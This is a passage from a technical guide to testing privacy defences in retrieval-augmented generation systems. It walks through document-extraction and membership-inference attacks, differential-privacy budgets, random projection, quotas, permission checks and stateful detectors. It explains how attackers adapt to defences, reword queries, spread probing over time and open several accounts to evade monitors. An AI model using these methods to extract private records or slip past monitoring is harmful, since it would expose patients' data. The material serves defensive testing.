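The four attacks did not include IKEA, and none was adapted to RAG-CT. An attacker who knew the rule could ask broader questions that match several documents about equally well, which RAG-CT treats as benign. Adding a similarity threshold would block queries that match everything poorly, but questions that match several documents moderately well could pass both checks. A tester should try such questions before relying on the combination.

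### Random projection

*Private Retrieval Augmented Generation via Random Projection* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) proposes a different defence. The system multiplies the embedding of every document and query by a secret matrix of random numbers, which leaves the vectors with fewer dimensions. Distances between them stay roughly the same, so ordinary retrieval should still work, but small changes in ranking may lead the system to retrieve a similar document instead of a sensitive one.

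They tested it in October 2026 against RAG-Thief's method and RAGCrawler, with at most 200 queries. The collection came from HotpotQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. The attack counted as recovering a chunk of 1,500 words if its reconstruction overlapped by more than 1,200:

| System | Chunks recovered by RAG-Thief's method | Chunks recovered by RAGCrawler |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 75% |
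| Random projection | 3% | 0% |
| Language model with no collection | 30% | 37% |

The last row makes the other two hard to interpret. The model in that row had no collection to leak, yet the attacks "recovered" about a third of the chunks from it, perhaps because it had memorised parts of Wikipedia. They recovered far fewer from the system with random projection. Protecting the collection can't reduce recovery below the level for a model with no collection, so the projection must also have disrupted what the model could produce by itself.

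When asked which of two film directors was born first, the protected system got the order right but gave wrong birth dates for both. Yao and colleagues count this as a success because the real dates stayed hidden. But the same behaviour could mislead a patient who asks the clinic when he stopped a drug, by giving him a plausible but wrong month.

The mathematics of random projection also gives little reason to expect strong protection for a document that closely matches a query. After projection to m dimensions, a cosine score s has a standard error of about (1 − s²)/√m. With m = 100, as in the main tests, the standard error would be about 0.03 for Mr K.'s letter, which scores 0.84, and about 0.06 for the next letter, which scores 0.63. Mr K.'s letter would almost always still rank first, and the model would read it regardless of who asked.

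The same paper nevertheless reports that projection cut the membership leakage measured with E-MIA from 99.6% to 0.7% on a collection of court cases. E-MIA asks about details in a document, so if the system no longer answered those questions better for documents in the collection than for other documents, ordinary users should have had trouble getting those details too. The HotpotQA results don't resolve this. The share of exactly correct answers was 12.5% without a defence, 11.3% with projection and 7.5% with no collection, but by word overlap, a looser measure, projection did no better than having no collection.

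The multi-round tests also used KNN-LM, an unusual architecture in which retrieved text influences the probability of each next word but doesn't go into the prompt. Yao and colleagues tested ordinary RAG with a simpler attack that repeated each query ten times. On company emails, projection reduced the number of personal items leaked from 217 to 3, but the language model was GPT-2, a 2019 model.

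The threat model allows the attacker to know that the system uses random projection, but not which matrix. Both attacks adapted to earlier answers, but neither used this knowledge or changed its method to suit the defence. An attacker who tailored the method to the defence could ask for the same fact in several ways and keep only the answers that agreed, since rewording can change which neighbours the retriever returns.

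### Scoring an extraction test

A single success rate can't describe these attacks, because an attack that reaches many documents may recover little sensitive information. In ALDEN's tests with Llama 2 and medical dialogues, the relevance attack recovered 445 different passages and 29 personal items. A much older attack with fixed queries, from *The Good and The Bad*, recovered only 103 passages but 88 personal items. The relevance attack would therefore worry an operator more if the main risk were a competitor copying the collection, while the older attack would be the greater concern if the risk were exposing patients' phone numbers.

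The tester should therefore plot three totals against the number of queries sent:

- **Documents reached:** the number of different documents that the model read when producing useful answers, taken from the retriever's log. The attacker doesn't see this log.
- **Facts recovered:** the number of facts, from a list prepared in advance, that someone could state using only the attacker's collected answers. One way to measure this is to give those answers to a separate language model and quiz it.
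- **Sensitive items recovered:** the number of different names, phone numbers, diagnoses or other protected details in the answers. Invented records planted in a test copy of the collection are useful here, because the model can't have memorised them.

The quiz needs two comparisons. The score of a model given none of the attacker's answers shows how many facts can be guessed. This comparison would have exposed the problem in the random-projection test. The score of a model given the original documents shows the best possible result.

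Blocked queries count towards the total, since the attacker still sent them. If an attack stops early, the plot should show where. In the SNAPRAG study, RAG-Thief stopped by itself after 350 queries on one of the five systems, having copied 16.5% of the documents. A table listing that result beside attacks with 2,000 queries would make the system look safer than it was. The formula for random draws gives a useful reference curve for the number of documents reached. An attack well below that curve is retrieving the same documents repeatedly and probably needs improvement.

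The tester should run the attacks first as published and then adapted to the defence, and check how accurately the system answers ordinary users' questions at the same settings. The curves also show how many queries an attacker needs to cause a serious loss, which an operator has to know before setting a quota.

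## Testing limits that span many queries

A quota counts earlier queries, but most of the defences described so far ignore them. Query rewriting, screening, Mirabel and fresh noise all treat a person's fiftieth question about Mr K.'s letter the same as the first. They can limit what each answer reveals, but they can't limit the total revealed by a series of answers unless each answer reveals nothing.

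Differential privacy shows this most clearly, because the limit on each answer is exact. In the clinic example, an epsilon of 0.1 per answer lets the system name adalimumab at most 33% of the time with Mr K.'s letter, compared with 30% without it. If the system draws new noise for each answer, an attacker can repeat the question and count how often the drug comes up:

| Answers collected | AUC |
|---|---|
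| 1 | 0.52 |
| 200 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.94 |

Each of the 1,000 answers meets the guarantee. To stop this attacker, the operator can set a privacy budget for the whole series of queries, monitor the query history for signs of an attack, or restrict who may ask and how often.

### How epsilons add up

Composition is the part of differential privacy that deals with repeated use. The simplest rule adds the epsilons, so 200 answers at 0.1 each have a total of 20. This assumes the worst case, in which every answer leaks as much as it can and all the leaks point the same way. In practice some answers will point towards membership and others away from it. Advanced composition takes this into account, in return for a small delta:

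total ε = ε√(2T ln(1/δ)) + Tε(e^ε − 1)

With T = 200 answers, an epsilon of 0.1 and a delta of 0.00001, the first term is 6.8 and the second is 2.1, for a total of about 8.9.

A total of 8.9 is less than half of 20, but it is still far too high to protect anyone, since it permits an AUC of 0.9999. To keep the total for 200 answers down to 1, the operator would have to lower the epsilon for each answer to about 0.014. The system could then name adalimumab at most 30.4% of the time with the letter, compared with 30% without it, so the letter would be practically useless to it.

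Advanced composition also helps only when there are many answers with small epsilons. At an epsilon of 0.1 per answer and the same delta, simple addition gives the lower total for up to 28 answers, so it is the right rule for MEntA's five questions. *From One Query to Many* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of privacy accounting in RAG, notes that the advanced formula does not improve on simple addition once the epsilon per answer reaches 0.69. Most published RAG designs operate well above that, where even the best possible rule barely helps. For 100 answers with an epsilon of 2 each, it lowers the total from 200 to 199.6.

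### What published budgets cover

Zhang compares five private designs. In three of them, DPSparseVoteRAG, DP-KSA and Grislain's DP-RAG, epsilon covers a single answer. DPSparseVoteRAG, a successor to DPVoteRAG, saves budget by using the private vote only for words that the model would not have produced without the documents. DP-KSA privately selects keywords and has the model write its answer from those alone. MURAG gives each document a budget that covers every answer. DP-SynRAG uses its whole budget once, to make a synthetic copy of the collection that replaces the original in the system.

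The last column below applies simple addition to the length of a full Interrogation Attack:

| Design | What the stated epsilon covers | Stated epsilon | Total after 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPSparseVoteRAG | One answer | 2 to 40 | 60 to 1,200 |
| DP-RAG | One answer | About 5 | About 150 |
| DP-KSA | One answer | 1 to 8 | 30 to 240 |
| MURAG | All answers | 10 | 10 |
| DP-SynRAG | The synthetic copy and anything made from it | 10 | 10 |

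An epsilon of 10 could therefore mean a total of 10 or 300 for the same attack, so an operator would learn very little from comparing only the stated figures.

All five designs protect documents, but their guarantees differ. Some compare a collection with the same collection minus one document, while others compare it with a collection where one document has been replaced. Replacing a document amounts to removing one and adding one, so converting the first kind of guarantee into the second doubles epsilon. The conversion can also raise delta, and a delta of 1 or more means there is no guarantee. For DP-SynRAG, the standard conversion raises delta from 0.001 to 22.

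The same thing happens when one person has several documents. With DPSparseVoteRAG at an epsilon of 10 and a delta of 0.0001, the standard conversion gives a patient with just two letters a delta of about 2.2. A more careful analysis of the design might give a better guarantee, but an operator can't assume it will. At the clinic, where most patients will have more than one letter, the operator should ask for a per-patient guarantee.

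The guarantee may also not cover every output that users see. Many RAG products list their sources under each answer. Mr K.'s letter can never appear in that list unless it is in the collection, so seeing it there proves that it is. No epsilon can cover this, because epsilon limits how many times more likely the letter's presence can make an output, and any multiple of zero is zero. The three designs that protect single answers, and MURAG, all assume that the retrieved documents stay hidden. DP-SynRAG can show its sources because they are synthetic.

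Two of the five designs come with tests against membership inference. At an epsilon of 10, the attacks had AUCs between 0.45 and 0.53, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The privacy guarantee can't explain these low scores, because an epsilon of 10 permits an AUC of 0.99995. The attacks were also weak on unprotected systems, with AUCs of only 0.61 to 0.66. One of them was the Interrogation Attack with 30 questions, which did far better in the tests by Naseh and colleagues. Zhang adds that the members and non-members came from different distributions, which makes the figures even harder to interpret.

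Zhang found no justification based on real deployments for the common choice of 10. That value seems to be roughly where the methods start to be useful.

### Who spends the budget, and what happens when it runs out

Suppose the clinic wants a total epsilon of at most 2 and each answer uses 0.1. By simple addition, that allows 20 answers. The operator has to decide who the limit applies to, for example each user separately or all users together.

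A system-wide budget is the safest option, but a busy service could hardly use it. All users would share the 20 answers, so a clinic that gets 500 queries a day would use them up in about an hour. After that, the model would have to refuse or answer from general knowledge.

If each user has a budget, everyone gets 20 answers, and the guarantee holds against anyone who acts alone. But if ten accounts pool their answers, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The protection from a per-user budget therefore depends on how well the operator controls who can open an account.

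MURAG gives each document its own budget, which applies no matter who sends the query, so using multiple accounts doesn't get around it. Each time a document's similarity score passes a set threshold, the system deducts from that document's budget, and it stops using the document when the budget is gone. The other documents stay available. This can work well for a collection whose users ask about many different things. In tests by MURAG's developers, most documents came up for only one or two of a hundred general-knowledge questions.

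Problems arise when several questions need the same document, because each document in those tests could serve only one query. Zhang calculates that a document relevant to 1% of queries has an even chance of being used up after about 70 queries, and one relevant to a quarter of queries after fewer than three. Mr K.'s follow-up questions would all need the same letter, so only his first question would get an answer from it.

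A malicious user could also exhaust budgets on purpose. MURAG deducts from the budget of every document that passes the threshold, including those that don't make the final top k, so a few broad questions about methotrexate could use up the budgets of all the methotrexate letters. The privacy guarantee would still hold, but patients would no longer get answers based on those letters.

Renewing the budget each month breaks the promise, because the letter stays the same and an attacker can combine January's answers with February's. A monthly budget of 2 adds up to 24 over a year.

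DP-SynRAG avoids all of this because its budget never runs out. However, its synthetic copy leaves out details that only one document contains, so no later query can retrieve them. It could suit a clinic that wants a chatbot to explain how psoriasis treatment usually goes, but it could not tell Mr K. when he stopped methotrexate.

### Detectors that remember earlier queries

Monitoring query history does not require adding noise. The system stores each query, compares new queries with stored ones, and acts when it finds a suspicious pattern.

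Researchers have tested this idea most thoroughly on image classifiers. Someone trying to fool a classifier through its public interface usually sends thousands of slightly different versions of one picture and watches how the output changes, which ordinary users rarely do. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) therefore proposed a detector that keeps a history of each account's queries and bans the account if a new picture is too close to earlier ones. Blacklight, a later detector, keeps one history for all accounts and rejects similar queries without banning anyone.

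Blacklight looked very strong against standard attacks. In *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) ran six of them on three sets of images, and none ever succeeded. Randomly rotating, shifting and zooming each picture, roughly the image equivalent of paraphrasing, helped the attacks only a little. Five of the six still had success rates of 0% or 1%, and the sixth reached 33% at best.

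They then built attacks that use the detector's rejections. A rejection means that two pictures were too similar, so the attacker can use early queries to find out how different the pictures have to be, then make later ones different enough to pass. On each set of images, the best of these attacks succeeded 99% to 100% of the time and needed about 1,500 to 10,600 queries on average. At commercial prices, the detectors added only $1 to $18 to the attacker's costs.

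Feng and colleagues beat the account-banning detector simply by moving to a new account after each ban. Every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time with fewer than 25 accounts, and the fastest needed two.

Feng and colleagues tried several changes to make existing detectors stricter, but the attacks' success rates stayed high. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive theoretical upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch at a given rate of false alarms.

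I would expect retrieval to be harder to monitor than image classification.

An image attacker has to send thousands of near-copies, while a MEntA attacker sends five questions about different facts. Blacklight clears its history once a day, and its developers estimated that an image attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to finish. A MEntA attacker who sent one question after each reset would finish on the fifth day.

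### What to monitor in a retrieval system

MEntA's questions all begin with a description of the target. A detector that compares the wording or embeddings of queries would probably detect this repetition unless the attacker reworded the description each time.

An attacker can reword the questions more easily than change which document they retrieve, because the attack works only if most of them retrieve the target. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest that when several related queries retrieve the same document within a short time, the system could ask for stronger authentication, refuse to answer for a while, or give shorter answers with fewer rare details. They also suggest extending Mirabel to look for overlap in meaning across a session. They present both as untested ideas for future work and warn that the Mirabel extension is not a complete solution.

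The alarm's limit is hard to set, as a rough calculation shows. With 500 queries a day and k = 3, each of the clinic's 5,000 documents comes up about twice a week on average. Suppose the alarm goes off when a document comes up five times in a week. If ordinary queries were spread at random, about 6% of documents would reach that limit, causing about 310 false alarms a week. Real traffic would probably cause more, since people ask follow-up questions. Raising the limit to ten would almost eliminate false alarms, but an attacker's five questions would then set off the alarm only about 6% of the time.

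Counting separately for each account reduces the false alarms, but an attacker with five accounts can ask one question from each. It also doesn't distinguish an attacker from Mr K., who has good reason to ask five questions about his own letter in one evening.

The timing of an alarm also matters, because one raised on the fifth question comes after the attacker has four answers. With the clinic's rates of 80% and 30%, an attacker who requires at least three correct answers out of four finds 82% of members, with a false-positive rate of 8%.

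The alarm can itself reveal that a document is in the collection. If the system refuses because Mr K.'s letter has come up too often, the refusal suggests that the letter is there. Questions about an absent letter may also set off the alarm if they keep retrieving the same similar document. Even so, a tester should compare how often the alarm goes off for documents in the collection and for documents outside it.

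Two of the RAG defences described earlier also use query history: Wang and colleagues' detector for query sequences, and Pallerla and colleagues' monitor of query overlap. Their results don't show how either defence handles reworded descriptions, slow probing or several accounts, so a tester needs to try all three.

### Quotas

A quota is much simpler than a detector, and its effect is easy to work out. Suppose each account may send 50 queries a day:

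| Attacker's aim | Queries | Days with one account | Days with ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check one document with MEntA | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Check one document with the Interrogation Attack | 30 | 1 | 1 |
| Check 1,000 documents with MEntA | 5,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Check 1,000 documents with the Interrogation Attack | 30,000 | 600 | 60 |
| Reach half of the clinic's documents by random draws | 1,155 | 24 | 3 |

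The quota doesn't protect Mr K. from an attacker who targets him specifically. Cutting it to four queries a day would delay MEntA only until the next morning, and would frustrate patients who have a fifth question. Charging for queries wouldn't deter the attacker much either, since Nguyen and colleagues report that MEntA uses up to 65 times fewer tokens than the Interrogation Attack.

Quotas slow down anyone who wants to check a long list of people or copy the collection, if accounts are hard to get. Getting ten accounts is hard when the clinic issues one per patient after checking identity, but easy when anyone with an email address can sign up.

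### Permission checks before retrieval

The defences described so far can't keep Mr K.'s letter from a stranger without also keeping it from Mr K. A permission check can, because it identifies who is asking. When Mr K. logs in, the retriever searches his letters and the public leaflets. When anyone else logs in, it searches a collection that doesn't include his letters. A stranger can then ask any number of questions, worded in any way, and the answers will be the same as if the letter didn't exist.

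This works only if the check comes before the ranking. If the retriever picks the top three documents first and then removes those the user may not see, a question about Mr K. leaves two documents when his letter is in the collection and three when it isn't. A less detailed answer can then reveal that the letter is there. Anything else the system computes from the whole collection, such as Mirabel's threshold or a cache of earlier answers, can leak information in the same way.

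Each document also needs the right permissions. If a nurse's meeting notes repeat the contents of Mr K.'s letter and all staff may read the notes, checking permissions on the letter does little to protect its contents.

Permission checks can't protect documents from people who are allowed to query them. A doctor at the clinic may need to search every patient's letters, and someone who steals the doctor's password could search them too. Some products also let people query documents they aren't allowed to read, such as an assistant that answers researchers' questions about patients in general. Monitoring and privacy budgets matter most in these cases, because a permission check has to let the queries through.

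Official guidance supports access control in general terms. Gouvernement du Québec's *AC-21(02) Recherche et récupération d'information* (2026), a security control for information systems in general, requires search and retrieval services to enforce the organisation's restrictions on sharing information. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, published a guide specific to RAG, *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, on 17 November 2026. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, as well as how external sources are selected, accessed and used. ANSSI warns that attackers are already using some of the published attacks on these systems.

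### The order of testing

A tester should begin with permission checks, because they can remove a leak completely without affecting legitimate users and can be tested without statistics. The tester sends the attack's queries from an account that isn't allowed to see the target, once with the target in the collection and once without it, and compares the lists of retrieved documents. Even one difference caused by the target is a fault. The tester then repeats the membership and extraction attacks from an account that is allowed to query the target, to find out how much leakage is left for the other remedies to deal with.

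Quotas come next because they are easy to implement. The tester takes the curves from the remaining attacks, picks a quota that ordinary users rarely reach, and runs the attacks again with as many accounts as a real attacker could plausibly open. The result should be the number of days the attacker needs to achieve each aim, as in the table above.

The tester next checks monitoring, first replaying several weeks of ordinary traffic to count false alarms. The tester then runs five versions of MEntA: the published attack, one that rewords the description in each question, one that spreads the questions over several weeks, one that spreads them over several accounts, and one that combines all three changes. For each version, the tester records how many answers the attacker got before the alarm, and scores documents using only the alarms to see whether these reveal membership.

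A privacy budget should be the last remedy tried, because it reduces answer quality the most. It is worth trying where people must query documents they aren't allowed to read and the earlier remedies have not stopped the leak. The tester calculates the total epsilon for everything that one attacker with several accounts could see about one person, and compares the measured AUC with the cap for that total. The tester also sends a long run of realistic queries and plots accuracy against position in the run, as Zhang recommends, because an average would not show whether accuracy falls later in the run, once the system has retired its most useful documents.

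The tester should add each new remedy to the earlier ones and repeat every attack each time, including those that have already failed, because a new remedy could itself leak information. For example, a monitor's refusals could tell an attacker something about a document that the quota alone would not reveal.
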